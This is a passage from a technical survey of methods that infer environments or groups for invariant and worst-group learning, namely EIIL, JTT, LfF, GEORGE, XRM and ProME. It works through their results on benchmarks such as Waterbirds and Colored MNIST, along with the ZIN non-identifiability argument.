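$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[y\mid S(x),e_1]-\mathbb{E}[y\mid S(x),e_2]\,\bigr|\Bigr].$$

By Proposition 1, if the reference model uses only a spurious feature $z$, the gap is largest when $e_1$ contains the examples whose label agrees with $z$ and $e_2$ contains the rest. This holds because, with labels and features coded as 0 or 1, an example with $z=1$ always has label 1 in $e_1$ and label 0 in $e_2$, and the reverse holds for $z=0$. The gap is therefore 1, the largest possible value.

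On Colored MNIST, a reference model that uses only colour has a gap of just 0.1 between the two original environments, because a red image has label 1 with probability 0.8 in one and 0.9 in the other. Ideally, EIIL puts the images whose colour agrees with the label, about 42,500 of the 50,000, in one environment and the other 7,500 in the second. Colour then predicts the label perfectly in one environment and is always wrong in the other, while shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in both. If the reference model gives the label suggested by the colour a probability of 0.85, EIIL's objective is 0.087 for the original environments and 0.44 for the inferred ones. The inferred environments therefore give an invariant learner much stronger evidence against relying on colour than the original ones do.

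However, putting all images with label 1 in one environment and all images with label 0 in the other also gives a gap of 1, since a red image then always has label 1 in one environment and never in the other. As with the cats and dogs, this division makes even the invariant feature look unreliable. Proposition 1 does not distinguish it from the useful division, but the gradient objective is zero for the division by label, because the colour model's positive and negative gradients cancel exactly within each environment.

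### Binning

The same ambiguity affects a simpler version of the method, which sorts examples into bins by the reference model's output, then puts examples with different labels in each bin into different environments. This maximises the gap in every bin, but it doesn't determine how to match the groups in one bin with those in the next. With ten bins there are 512 equally good divisions, one of which is the division by label. Creager acknowledges that several optimal divisions exist.

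In practice, the binned version divided the data by the reference model's errors. On Colored MNIST, the reference model was so confident that its outputs filled only two bins. One inferred environment contained its mistakes and the other its correct answers. The final model scored 69.0%, about the same as with the gradient search. For a dataset of 269,038 online comments, Creager and colleagues therefore used the errors directly, and the gradient search did not improve the results. Just Train Twice, a method published at about the same time, starts by dividing the data in the same way.

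### Results

The table compares EIIL with ERM, adversarially reweighted learning (ARL), and methods given the environments or groups. It shows accuracy on the shifted test data for Colored MNIST and Adult-Confounded, and worst-group accuracy for the other two datasets.

| Dataset | ERM | ARL | EIIL | Given environments or groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 13.8% | 20.7% | 68.4% | 65.5% (IRM) |
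| Waterbirds | 60.3% | – | 78.7% | 84.6% (Group DRO) |
| CivilComments | 61.6% | – | 67.0% | 69.8% (Group DRO) |
| Adult-Confounded | 31.1% | 61.3% | 78.8% | – |

On Colored MNIST, EIIL beat IRM by 2.9 points. The lead is small, but with standard deviations of 2.7 and 2.3 points over ten runs, it is probably not due to chance. A network given only grey images reached 72.6%. Creager and colleagues used IRM's default settings for both methods. IRM's developers had chosen those settings using the test environment, so EIIL benefited from that choice too.

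On Waterbirds, EIIL with Group DRO closed about three-quarters of the gap between ERM and Group DRO with the true groups, and average accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 96.9%. Most of the landbirds on water and waterbirds on land ended up in the same inferred environment. This is the best evidence that EIIL can find useful environments in photographs, although the reported accuracies have no measure of variation between runs. The settings came from Sagawa and colleagues, who chose them using validation data in which the small groups were better represented.

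The CivilComments result provides much weaker evidence. The task is to recognise toxic comments, and ordinary models do badly on comments that mention certain identity groups. Creager and colleagues tuned the reference model along with everything else, using worst-group accuracy on validation data, and the one they selected gave the same answer for every comment. Its mistakes were all the comments with the other label, so EIIL was equivalent to Group DRO with the class labels as environments. The gain of 5.4 points therefore came from balancing performance on toxic and non-toxic comments, and EIIL had discovered nothing about identity groups.

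### Income prediction

In Creager and colleagues' version of Adult-Confounded, 94% of men and 6% of women have high incomes in the training data, and the test data reverse these percentages. We can use each method's accuracy on the two sets to estimate how often it was right for people who fit the training pattern for their sex and for people who did not. ERM was right for 97% of the first group and 27% of the second, ARL for 73% and 61%, and EIIL, which scored 69.7% in training, for 69% and 79%. A predictor that ignored sex would have similar accuracy in both groups, so EIIL seems to have overcorrected slightly, which raises its accuracy on the reversed test data.

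In an ablation by Creager and colleagues, full EIIL scored 79.8% on the reversed data, EIIL without the IRMv1 penalty scored 69.2%, and IRM with random environments scored 17.6%. The division helps even without the penalty because the loss weights both environments equally, so each example in the smaller one counts for more. Most of the gain over ERM therefore came from reweighting the reference model's mistakes, and the invariance penalty added about ten points.

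Creager and colleagues point out that these scores are optimistic, because they tried 20 random settings for each method and kept the one that did best on the test data. Huang and colleagues chose their settings using held-out training data. This may partly explain why EIIL scored lower in their comparison, at 70.2%, although their shift was slightly milder.

### Fairness without demographic labels

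EIIL's search for the worst division comes from research on fairness for unrecorded groups. One method from that research, *multicalibration*, requires a model's scores to be accurate in every group that a simple function can identify. For example, in each such group, about 70% of the people with a score of 70% should have the predicted outcome. *Multiaccuracy* requires only that the average prediction match the average outcome in each group.

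A related criterion, *group sufficiency*, requires people with the same score to have the same average outcome whatever their group. If we treat groups as environments and a model's score as its representation, this is the invariance condition. Creager and colleagues could therefore use the IRMv1 penalty to train neural networks towards group sufficiency. Earlier theoretical work had shown that ERM tends to satisfy the criterion by itself, but only for strongly convex losses, which rules out neural networks.

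"Environment Inference for Invariant Learning" uses a hypothetical hospital that serves two populations during the COVID-19 pandemic to explain why reweighting may not be enough. At first, most patients from one population are sick and most from the other are well, so a model can predict illness well by detecting a patient's population. Later, the infection rates reverse and the model fails. Adversarially reweighted learning (ARL) puts more weight on patients whom the model misdiagnoses, but the best model under the new weights may still use population membership. An invariance penalty directly discourages the model from relying on the relation between population and illness, because that relation changes.

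On Adult-Confounded, EIIL brought the calibration curves of the four groups defined by race and sex closer together than ARL did, though some differences remained. Neither method had access to the group labels. Equal calibration is only one definition of fairness, and it often conflicts with giving every group the same rate of positive predictions. Creager and colleagues also warn that better generalisation may not fix unfairness caused by the choice of prediction target or by how the data were collected.

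### When the reference model learns the right feature

EIIL works only if the reference model relies on the feature that the final model should reject. Creager and colleagues tested this on Colored MNIST by varying the label noise, which is the share of labels they flipped. Colour is assigned after the flipping, so it agrees with the label in 85% of the pooled training images at any noise level. Shape agrees with the label in 75% of images when the noise is 25%, but in 95% when the noise is 5%. ERM therefore relies more on colour when the noise is above 15% and more on shape when it is below.

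| Label noise | Agreement of shape with label | Result in the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | Above 90% | ERM does well and EIIL fails |
| 10% to 20% | 80% to 90% | EIIL beats ERM but does worse than IRM with the original environments |
| Above 20% | Below 80% | EIIL matches or beats IRM with the original environments |

They then replaced the ERM reference with a hand-coded rule that used only colour. With this reference, EIIL did fairly well at every noise level and came close to the network given only grey images. The images and labels were the same as before, so the failure at low noise came from the reference model.

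For example, if 5% of the labels are flipped and the reference model uses only shape, its mistakes are exactly the 2,500 images with flipped labels. As when we divided the photographs by whether the animal matched the label, the invariant feature (here, shape) predicts the label in one environment and the opposite label in the other, while colour agrees with the label 85% of the time in both. The learner therefore relies on colour, which is right for only 10% of the test images, whereas shape would be right for 95%.

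With intermediate noise, the reference model uses both colour and shape. Suppose each feature agrees with the label 85% of the time, and the model follows one of them at random when they disagree. Each feature then agrees with the label in 92.5% of the model's correct answers and 42.5% of its mistakes. Both look equally unreliable, so splitting the data this way gives the learner no reason to prefer shape.

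Creager and colleagues found the same dependence in a version of the regression example from *Invariant Risk Minimization*, where the spurious feature is a noisy copy of the label. The ERM reference model relied mostly on that feature. The squared error in the weights on the invariant feature was 0.83 for ERM, 0.67 for IRM with the true environments and 0.15 for EIIL. When they built reference models that relied on the spurious feature to varying degrees, EIIL did well only when this reliance was high.

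### Stopping the reference model early

On Waterbirds, Creager and colleagues trained the reference model for only one epoch (one pass through the data) and the final model for 300. They found that training the reference model for longer gave worse results. They suggest that a network learns the background first, so its performance differs sharply between groups early in training and less so later.

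A fully trained network is a poor reference because all its gradients $g_i$ are negative once it fits every training image. The gradients then cannot cancel, so the objective equals $\frac1N\sum_i|g_i|$ under every possible division, and the search has no basis for choosing one division over another.

Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, analyse the early stage mathematically for a two-layer network. In their model, each input is the sum of a core feature $v_c$ for its class, a spurious feature $v_s$ and noise. Early in training, the contributions of the two features to the output grow in proportion to

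$$\|v_c\|^2\,\frac{n_c}{n}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \|v_s\|^2\,\frac{n_{c,s}-n_{c',s}}{n},$$

where $n_c$ is the size of the class, $n_{c,s}$ is the number of its examples with the spurious feature, and $n_{c',s}$ is the number in the other class. For landbirds and land backgrounds, the counts are 3,682 and 3,498 − 56 = 3,442. The background would therefore grow faster than the bird if its squared strength were more than 7% greater. For waterbirds and water backgrounds, it would need to be about 27% greater.

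A little later in training, noise also affects how much each feature contributes to the network's output. If the spurious feature's noise-to-signal ratio is a tenth of the core feature's, the core feature contributes at most about 0.14 to the output for a majority example, whose label is $+1$ or $-1$. In an experiment on a version of Colored MNIST, colour almost entirely determined the network's output until the second epoch.

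These results support early stopping when the spurious feature is simpler than the invariant one, as it is in both datasets. But the theory concerns strength and noise, and doesn't imply that spurious features are generally simpler. If the invariant feature is easier to learn, early stopping produces a reference model that relies on it, and EIIL may fail as it did with low label noise.

### Choosing a reference model

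Creager explains that ordinary invariant learning assumes someone has recorded useful environments, whereas EIIL assumes that the reference model is not robust to the shift in question. He suggests choosing a reference model that performs much worse on validation data with a similar kind of shift than on the training data. This requires some knowledge of the shift and data that show it.

Huang and colleagues argue that a suitable reference model is hard to guarantee because the shift is normally unknown during training. Their method, EDNIL, also starts from an ERM model but doesn't freeze it. It gives a network a separate output for each environment and assigns each example to the output that predicts it best. One penalty stops the environments from merely copying the labels, and another discourages divisions under which the current invariant predictor has unequal losses. The invariant predictor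 trains alongside this network, so training can correct a poor start. Huang and colleagues report that EDNIL is less sensitive than EIIL to the choice of ERM model.

Repeating EIIL is another option. Creager found an early attempt unstable, but notes that other researchers later made a repeated version work. Some newer methods still maximise an invariance penalty, including the one Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) propose in *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning under Mixed Shifts*. When environments are unknown, their method updates them during training and bases each example's membership on auxiliary information instead of a frozen model's mistakes.

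In practice, it is hard to decide when to stop training EIIL's reference model. Yang and colleagues point out that EIIL and similar methods rely heavily on validation data with group labels to make this choice. Relying on even a small labelled set weakens the claim that the method needs no group information. Without such a set, a user cannot easily tell whether the reference model's mistakes come from a shortcut, noisy labels or too little training.

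## Inferring groups from mistakes, clusters and margins

Mistakes are one sign that a model handles some examples differently. It may also take longer to fit them, or represent them separately from the rest of their class in its feature space. Several methods use these signals to divide examples into groups, then train a second model with Group DRO or simple reweighting. Unlike EIIL, they don't search for a division that violates invariance.

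### Clusters within each class

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) introduced GEORGE in *No Subclass Left Behind*. The method takes the activations of an ERM model's last hidden layer, reduces their dimension and clusters them within each class. It then trains a new model with Group DRO, using the clusters as groups. Standard clustering often missed small clusters, which tend to be the rare subclasses with the most errors. GEORGE therefore makes more clusters than seem necessary and filters out the spurious ones.

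The model's own features are a good place to look for subclasses because its prediction is a fixed function of them. Two subclasses with the same feature distribution would have the same error rate, so a gap in error rates means that their feature distributions differ. A larger gap makes the subclasses easier to separate.

On Waterbirds, GEORGE raised worst-group accuracy from 63.3% to 76.2%. On CelebA it reached only 53.7%, compared with 40.3% for ERM and 89.3% for Group DRO with the true groups, because its clusters did not separate blond men from blond women. The cluster that best matched blond men contained about 88% of them, but only about 14% of its members were men, so when Group DRO gave that cluster more weight, most of the weight went to blond women. When Sohoni and colleagues instead clustered features from a large pre-trained image model, men made up about 93% of the matching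 cluster and worst-group accuracy rose to 87.3%. On the other datasets the ERM features worked better, and GEORGE has no automatic way to choose which features to cluster.

On ISIC, a set of skin-lesion images labelled benign or malignant, GEORGE also found a group of harder cases but could not improve the model's performance on them. An ERM model had an AUC of 0.957 overall, but 0.922 on images without the coloured patch that makes nearly half of the benign images easy to recognise. In 70% of runs, GEORGE found a cluster of benign images in which at least 77% had needed a biopsy, compared with under 7% in every other cluster. On these harder cases, the AUC was 0.875 with ERM and 0.876 with GEORGE. A hospital that knew about the cluster could still avoid using one decision threshold for all patients, since a single threshold would miss more cancers than intended among the harder cases.

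### Examples that a biased model finds hard

In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) first examined when a spurious correlation does harm. They used a version of Colored MNIST with ten digits and ten colours, in which 99% of the training images had the colour that went with their digit. A network trained to recognise digits scored 50.3% on test images with balanced colours, compared with 96.4% when its training colours were balanced too. A network trained to recognise colours scored almost 100% in both cases. The correlation was equally strong in both tasks, but it did harm only when the spurious feature was easier to learn than the intended one.

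Their method, also called Learning from Failure (LfF), trains two networks at the same time. The first should become as biased as possible. If $p$ is the probability it gives to the correct label, its loss is the *generalised cross-entropy*:

$$\frac{1-p^q}{q},\qquad\text{whose gradient is } p^q \text{ times that of ordinary cross-entropy.}$$

With $q=0.7$, the factor $p^q$ is 0.93 for an example with $p=0.9$ and 0.20 for one with $p=0.1$. The network therefore learns mostly from examples it already fits well and little from the exceptions.

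The second network weights each example by how hard the biased network finds it in comparison:

$$W=\frac{\ell_B}{\ell_B+\ell_D},$$

where $\ell_B$ and $\ell_D$ are the cross-entropy losses of the biased and the second network. If the biased network gives the correct label a probability of 0.05 and the second gives it 0.5, the weight is 0.81. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.8, it is 0.04.

LfF depends on deliberately biasing the first network. On the ten-colour task, LfF scored 74.0%, but when Nam and colleagues trained the first network with ordinary cross-entropy, the second scored 49.9%, no better than ERM. The first network had then learned some of the digits' shapes as well as the colours, so its losses could no longer be used to identify the images with unusual colours.

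Like EIIL, LfF relies on the spurious feature being easier to learn. Nam and colleagues compare the training pattern they observed with that of networks trained on noisy labels, which fit common patterns before random labels. A mislabelled example can therefore receive a high weight for the same reason as a waterbird on land.

### Upweighting the training errors

*Just Train Twice* (JTT; Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) is simpler. It trains an ERM model for a limited number of epochs and collects the training examples that the model gets wrong. It then trains a second ERM model from scratch on data in which each of these examples appears $\lambda$ times and every other example once. The second model is trained without an invariance penalty or a worst-group loss.

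The table gives the reported worst-group accuracies. Every method used group labels on validation data for tuning, but only Group DRO used group labels in training.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| LfF | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO, true groups | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

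On average, JTT closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and Group DRO. The CivilComments result is weak evidence that JTT finds hidden groups, because balancing the two labels in that dataset also brings worst-group accuracy close to Group DRO's.

The errors that JTT collects identify the hidden groups much less precisely than these results suggest. On the Waterbirds dataset, they included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but those images made up only 19% of the errors. We calculate from the reported rates that about 27% of the errors were landbirds on water and 53% were waterbirds on water, their usual background. Waterbirds are the rarer class, and a model trained only briefly makes more mistakes on them whatever the background.

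JTT therefore balances the classes as well as the backgrounds, and both effects matter. When Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. When they replaced every example in the set with a random one from the same group, accuracy fell only to 86.0%, so the mix of groups matters far more than the choice of images within each group. On MultiNLI, where JTT gained least, the worst group made up 2.2% of the error set and 1.0% of the training data. The error set contained roughly 30% of the training examples, so upweighting it did little for that group in particular.

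Frequently updating the error set during training made the results worse. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 88.6% with an update every 50 epochs of the second model's training and 77.1% with an update every 10. One plausible reason is that once a model stops relying on the background, its mistakes no longer reveal the background. CVaR has a similar problem, since it reselects the highest-loss examples at each step. On Waterbirds, the share of waterbirds on land among these examples fluctuated between 1% and 10% during training.

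The length of the first training run matters too. On Waterbirds, JTT did well when the first model trained for 40 to 60 epochs and worse with fewer or more. When settings were chosen by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, JTT scored 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, both below the ERM results in the table.

### Cross-risk minimisation

Pezeshki and colleagues designed *cross-risk minimisation* (XRM) to remove this dependence on a well-chosen stopping point. It has five steps.

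1. Assign each training example at random to one of two networks. That network trains on the example, and the other never does.
2. Train both networks on their own halves, with a loss that gives each class equal weight.
3. At every training step, compare each example's label with the prediction of the network that does not train on it. If they differ, replace the label with the prediction, with a probability that rises with the network's confidence.
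4. Repeat this with several settings and keep the pair of networks that has changed the most labels by the end.
5. Put an example in one environment if either network gets its original label wrong, and in the other environment if both get it right.

EIIL and JTT rely on a network's mistakes, but a network that has memorised its training data makes none on that data. Training a separate network on each half of the data addresses this problem, because a network that has memorised its own half can still misclassify images in the other. For example, it has not seen the other half's images of waterbirds on land, so their backgrounds can still mislead it.

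Held-out mistakes are not enough by themselves, though. An ordinary network classifies many of the exceptions correctly, so the exceptions would end up split between the two environments. Changing the labels makes the networks more biased. For $n$ classes, if the held-out network gives its preferred class a probability $p$, the chance of replacing the label with that class is

$$\frac{n}{n-1}\left(p-\frac1n\right),\qquad\text{which is } 2p-1 \text{ for two classes.}$$

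The chance is zero at $p=0.5$, where the network is only guessing, and rises to 50% at $p=0.75$, 80% at $p=0.9$ and 100% at $p=1$. This keeps the random predictions of untrained networks from scrambling the labels.

The chance of changing a label applies at every step, so it mostly determines how soon the label changes. At $p=0.6$, the chance per step is 20%, but a mistake that persists for ten steps has an 89% chance of changing the label. A label can change back if the held-out network's prediction changes.

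Colored MNIST shows how the process reinforces itself. Suppose both networks rely on colour, which agrees with the label in 85% of the pooled training images, and predict with a confidence of 0.85. An image whose colour disagrees with its label then has a 70% chance per step of being relabelled to match its colour. After three steps, only about 3% of these images still have their original labels. Colour now agrees with almost every label, so a network trained on these labels becomes more confident in colour and less likely to use shape. Eventually the labels match the colours, and the networks become the fully biased reference model that EIIL requires.

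Pezeshki and colleagues checked this effect on images with a handwritten digit in the top half and a piece of clothing in the bottom half. The task was to recognise the clothing, but the digit agreed with the label in 99% of the training images. When they blanked out the digits, the outputs of an XRM network became almost constant, while those of an ERM network still varied with the clothing. Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% with XRM's groups and 85.3% with the true groups, while ERM reached 50.7%.

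Pezeshki and colleagues use the number of labels changed in step 4 to choose settings, so they don't need a validation set with group labels. Each change marks a confident mistake on a held-out example, so more changes should mean that the networks rely more on a spurious feature. On Waterbirds, the count rose and fell with the final model's worst-group accuracy. The setting with the most changes reached 87.3%, and many different settings did nearly as well. But a network can also make many mistakes because it has learned nothing useful, for instance if it predicts the same class for every example. They therefore discard any setting for which the networks misclassify every example of one class.

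The rule in step 5 counts a mistake by either network because each example was held out from only one network's training. The same rule divides the validation data, so users can choose the final model's settings without recorded groups. For Group DRO, each combination of class and inferred environment forms a group, which gives four groups in a two-class task. The short program printed in the paper overwrites the training labels as it changes them and then applies the step 5 rule to the overwritten labels, so most of the changed examples would no longer count as mistakes. Keeping the original labels for this step avoids the problem.

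### XRM on seven datasets

The table shows the worst-group accuracy of Group DRO with three sources of groups, as means and standard deviations over ten runs. Without annotations, the groups are in effect the classes. MetaShift is a set of 3,499 photographs, and ImageNetBG tests whether a model relies on the backgrounds of images from nine classes.

| Dataset | No annotations | Human annotations | XRM |
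|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 67.3 ± 0.6 | 86.5 ± 0.5 | 88.1 ± 0.9 |
| CelebA | 68.4 ± 2.1 | 88.3 ± 2.1 | 89.1 ± 1.3 |
| MultiNLI | 68.6 ± 1.4 | 73.4 ± 4.8 | 72.1 ± 1.0 |
| CivilComments | 66.6 ± 1.1 | 73.8 ± 0.6 | 72.2 ± 0.8 |
| Colored MNIST | 9.9 ± 0.0 | 10.1 ± 0.2 | 69.7 ± 1.1 |
| MetaShift | 72.5 ± 3.0 | 80.3 ± 0.9 | 77.5 ± 1.0 |
| ImageNetBG | 78.3 ± 0.9 | 78.2 ± 0.9 | 78.2 ± 1.2 |
| Average | 61.7 | 70.1 | 78.1 |

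XRM's eight-point lead over human annotations comes entirely from Colored MNIST, where the difference is 59.6 points. This adds 8.5 points to the average over the seven datasets. On the other six, XRM averages 79.5% and human annotations average 80.1%.

In Colored MNIST, the human annotations are the two original training environments, which do not stop Group DRO from relying on colour. XRM instead separates the images whose colour disagrees with their label. A person who knew about the colours could have made the same division, so even this result does not show that XRM finds better groups than a person who knows the problem.

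XRM trails human annotations on MetaShift, CivilComments and MultiNLI. The gap on MultiNLI is small compared with the variation between runs, but the gaps on MetaShift (2.8 points) and CivilComments (1.6 points) are probably real. On ImageNetBG, groups from any source make no difference. XRM's most impressive results are therefore on Waterbirds and CelebA, where it gained about 21 points over Group DRO without annotations and matched or slightly beat human annotations.

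The inferred groups work better with some learners than with others. With *subsampling*, which discards examples until every group is the size of the smallest, XRM's groups gave 77.7% on Waterbirds and 44.6% on CivilComments, compared with 87.1% and 71.1% for human-annotated groups. The same combination scored 72.9% on CivilComments in the 2023 version of the paper, so small changes in the experiment may affect the result a great deal. One possible reason is that a small or badly inferred group determines how much data is left.

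Pezeshki and colleagues also tried XRM on PACS, a dataset with more than two recorded environments. It shows seven kinds of object in four styles: photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The experiment trains on three styles and tests on the fourth, for each style in turn. They combined XRM with CORAL, which makes the distribution of features similar across environments. Accuracy on the worst style was 77.3% with XRM's two environments, 77.7% with the recorded styles, 72.6% with ERM and 71.6% with a random division.

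XRM's environments matched the styles only for some classes. For houses, 97% of the paintings went into one environment and all the sketches into the other, but all the dogs went into a single environment. XRM evidently did not need to recover the recorded environments on PACS. On DomainNet, which has six styles and 345 classes, its two inferred environments were a poorer substitute for the recorded styles. When the test style was real photographs, accuracy was 42.1% with ERM, 50.4% with XRM and 60.0% with the recorded styles.

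### When a confident mistake is a wrong label

XRM does not guarantee that held-out mistakes come from a spurious feature. Pezeshki and colleagues point to an earlier method, CrossSplit, that also trains two networks on separate halves of the data and corrects labels. CrossSplit treats a confident held-out mistake as a sign that the label is wrong, while XRM treats it as a sign that the network is biased. Both causes can occur in the same dataset, and the prediction looks the same in either case.

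Even a little label noise would cause problems for XRM on Waterbirds. If annotators had mislabelled 1% of the images at random, about 35 of the 3,498 landbirds on land would be labelled "waterbird". Networks that rely on the background would confidently predict "landbird" for these images, just as they do for the 56 real waterbirds on land. XRM would therefore put both kinds of image in the same group, and nearly 40% of that group would be mislabelled. With 5% noise, the share would be more than three-quarters. Group DRO would then give extra weight to the wrong labels.

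The strong results on Colored MNIST, where 25% of labels are flipped, do not resolve this concern, because colour there usually follows the final label, flipped or not. The predictions of networks that rely on colour therefore differ from flipped labels no more often than from correct ones. Ordinary annotation errors have no such relation to the spurious feature.

The number of changed labels doesn't distinguish the two kinds of feature either. On Colored MNIST, a pair of networks that relied only on colour would change about 15% of the labels, and a pair that relied only on shape would change about 25%. If both pairs were available, XRM would choose the second, and its environments would make shape look unreliable. This doesn't happen in practice because networks learn colour first. With 5% label noise, XRM would choose the colour-based pair, which is the useful one, if some setting produced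 it. If every pair had learned shape, XRM would fail as EIIL does at low noise.

There is still no theory of when XRM works. Pezeshki and colleagues explain that the usual tools do not apply, because the networks' target labels keep changing during training. They also expect the networks' calibration to matter, since the rule for changing labels depends on confidence.

### Prototype margins during training

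*ProME*, from August 2026, addresses a different problem with two-stage methods. The reference model's features may differ from the final model's, so groups that suit the reference model may not suit the final one. ProME therefore infers its environments from the model it is training, after a short period of ERM.

The classifier compares an example's features $\phi(x)$ with a *prototype* for each class, which is the average of the features in that class, scaled to length 1. The *prototype margin* measures how much closer the example is to its own class than to the other:

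$$s(x,y)=\cos(\phi(x),\mu_y)-\cos(\phi(x),\mu_{1-y}).$$

If the features of a waterbird on land have a cosine of 0.4 with the waterbird prototype and 0.7 with the landbird prototype, its margin is 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3. ProME puts the half of the training examples with the lowest margins in one environment and the rest in the other. It then continues training on these environments with the penalties from IRMv1 and REx, saving copies of the network along the way.

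The last stage uses validation data with group labels. For each saved copy of the network, ProME freezes the network and replaces its classifier with a new last layer, fitted to this data with every group weighted equally. It then keeps the copy with the best worst-group accuracy on the same data. Choosing a copy before refitting could discard a network that has learned good features but has a poor classifier.

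A median split needs no estimate of how many examples the spurious feature misclassifies, but it makes the two environments fairly similar. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, and only 240 show birds on mismatched backgrounds, so these can make up at most 10% of the low-margin half. *ProME* reports that mismatched birds make up 68% of the low-margin environment and 1% of the other, but those percentages can only describe the test images it plots, where mismatched birds are far more common. From the split's reported accuracy on the training data, we can estimate that about 96% of the mismatched birds fall in the low-margin half. The background then agrees with the label for about 90% of the images in that half and over 99% in the other. An ideal split based on a background-based model's mistakes would give 0% and 100%, which is much stronger evidence that the background is unreliable.

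The first of the theory's three parts gives conditions under which mismatched examples have the lowest margins. ERM must have learned the spurious feature, so that the feature raises the margin for matched examples and lowers it for mismatched ones. Other variation in the margin must be smaller than this effect.

The second part concerns how stable the division is. If the network's features change slightly, only examples with margins close to the median can switch environments. The division is less stable when many margins lie near the median, or when the features of a class average to nearly zero.

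The third part links performance on the inferred environments to performance on the true groups. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Suppose every true group is within a distance $\rho$ of one of the inferred environments. For two environments and a loss between 0 and 1, the risk on the worst true group is then at most

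$$\bar R+\sqrt{\mathcal{P}_{\text{REx}}}+\rho,$$

where $\bar R$ is the average risk of the two environments and $\mathcal{P}_{\text{REx}}$ is the variance of their risks. This alignment condition decides whether the guarantee has any value, and the paper does not estimate $\rho$.

On Waterbirds, $\rho$ is far too large for the theorem to give a useful guarantee. Even if all 56 waterbirds on land were in the same half, they would make up only 2.3% of it. The event "the image shows a waterbird on land" has a probability of 1 in the true group and at most 0.023 in either inferred environment, so $\rho$ is at least 0.977. The theorem can then guarantee a worst-group accuracy of at most 2.3%, so it cannot explain good performance on that group.

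ProME's measured performance is very good. The table compares it with XRM and with *deep feature reweighting* (DFR), which refits the last layer of an ordinary ERM network on validation data with group labels.

| Method | Use of validation group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRM with Group DRO | None | 88.1% | 89.1% | 72.2% | 83.1% |
| DFR | Fitting and selection | 92.9% | 88.3% | 70.1% | 83.8% |
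| ProME | Fitting and selection | 93.1% | 89.3% | 78.7% | 87.0% |

ProME has the highest average among the compared methods that use validation labels this way. Most of its lead over DFR comes from CivilComments. The other methods' results come from their own papers, so differences in the experiments may explain part of the gap.

The controlled experiments on Waterbirds show more clearly what the environments contribute. In each row of the next table, the researchers changed one part of ProME's first stage and left the refitting unchanged.

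| First stage | Before refitting | After refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Margins from the model in training | 78.9% | 90.3% |
| Losses instead of margins | 81.2% | 91.6% |
| No invariance penalty | 73.0% | 90.7% |
| Margins from a frozen reference model | 69.0% | 90.6% |

Before the refitting, taking margins from the model in training instead of a frozen reference model added about ten points, and the invariance penalty added about six. Afterwards, all four versions were within 1.3 points of each other, which is less than some of them varied between runs. Splitting by loss did at least as well as splitting by margin throughout.

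The data used for refitting mattered much more. With the same network, a last layer fitted to balanced groups from the training set reached 73.8% on Waterbirds, and one fitted to the validation set reached 92.5%. The gap was under two points on CelebA, whose smallest training group has 1,387 images, compared with 56 in Waterbirds. Choosing among several refitted copies also helped on CelebA: a single saved copy reached 86.9%, and the best of several reached 89.3%. A set of randomly chosen copies did slightly better, at 89.9%.

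## What input and label data alone cannot determine

XRM and ProME find useful groups in Waterbirds because networks tend to learn the background before the bird. If networks learned the bird first, the same procedures could make the bird look unreliable. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that, in general, no method can find the invariant features from inputs and labels alone.

### One table, two explanations

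The counterexample has a label $Y$ and two binary features, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Two different processes could have produced the data, which come from two equally large environments.

- In process 1, $X_1$ is the invariant feature. It agrees with the label 75% of the time in both environments, while $X_2$ agrees 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other.
- In process 2, $X_2$ is the invariant feature. It agrees with the label 85% of the time in both environments, while $X_1$ agrees 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other.

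Within each environment, the two features disagree with the label independently of each other, so we can multiply their rates to get the results in the table.

| Features that agree with the label | Process 1, first environment | Process 1, second environment | Process 2, first environment | Process 2, second environment | Pooled data, either process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.600 | 0.675 | 0.680 | 0.595 | 0.6375 |
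| Only $X_1$ | 0.150 | 0.075 | 0.120 | 0.105 | 0.1125 |
| Only $X_2$ | 0.200 | 0.225 | 0.170 | 0.255 | 0.2125 |
| Neither | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.030 | 0.045 | 0.0375 |

In process 1, for example, both features agree with the label in $0.75\times0.8=0.600$ of the first environment and $0.75\times0.9=0.675$ of the second, which average 0.6375. Process 2 gives $0.8\times0.85=0.680$ and $0.7\times0.85=0.595$, with the same average. The averages in the other three rows also match.

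A learner that sees only the pooled data therefore cannot tell the two processes apart and must choose the same predictor for both. More data would only make its estimates of the same four numbers more precise. The wrong choice greatly reduces accuracy in a test environment where the spurious feature agrees with the label 10% of the time. There, a rule based on $X_1$ is right 75% of the time under process 1 and 10% under process 2, while a rule based on $X_2$ is right 10% of the time under process 1 and 85% under process 2.

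### Theorem 1

The problem extends beyond these numbers. Lin and colleagues define the invariant features as the direct causes of the label, because the label's relation to its causes survives changes elsewhere in the system. Their Theorem 1 states that, for any pooled distribution in which the spurious features are related to the label, a different process generates exactly the same distribution. At least one feature that was spurious in the original process is invariant in this other one.

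The proof reverses the order in which nature generates the variables. For a single invariant feature $X_v$ and spurious features $X_s$, the new process draws $X_s$ first, then the label given $X_s$, then $X_v$ given both:

$$P(X_s)\,P(Y\mid X_s)\,P(X_v\mid Y,X_s)=P(X_v,X_s,Y).$$

This is the chain rule of probability, so it always holds. In the new process, $X_s$ causes the label and $X_v$ is an effect. The proof reconstructs only the pooled distribution. It doesn't specify how the new process varies between environments, but the counterexample does.

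The theorem allows environment inference to succeed on real data, but only when the method makes a correct assumption beyond the inputs and labels.

### Colored MNIST with the roles exchanged

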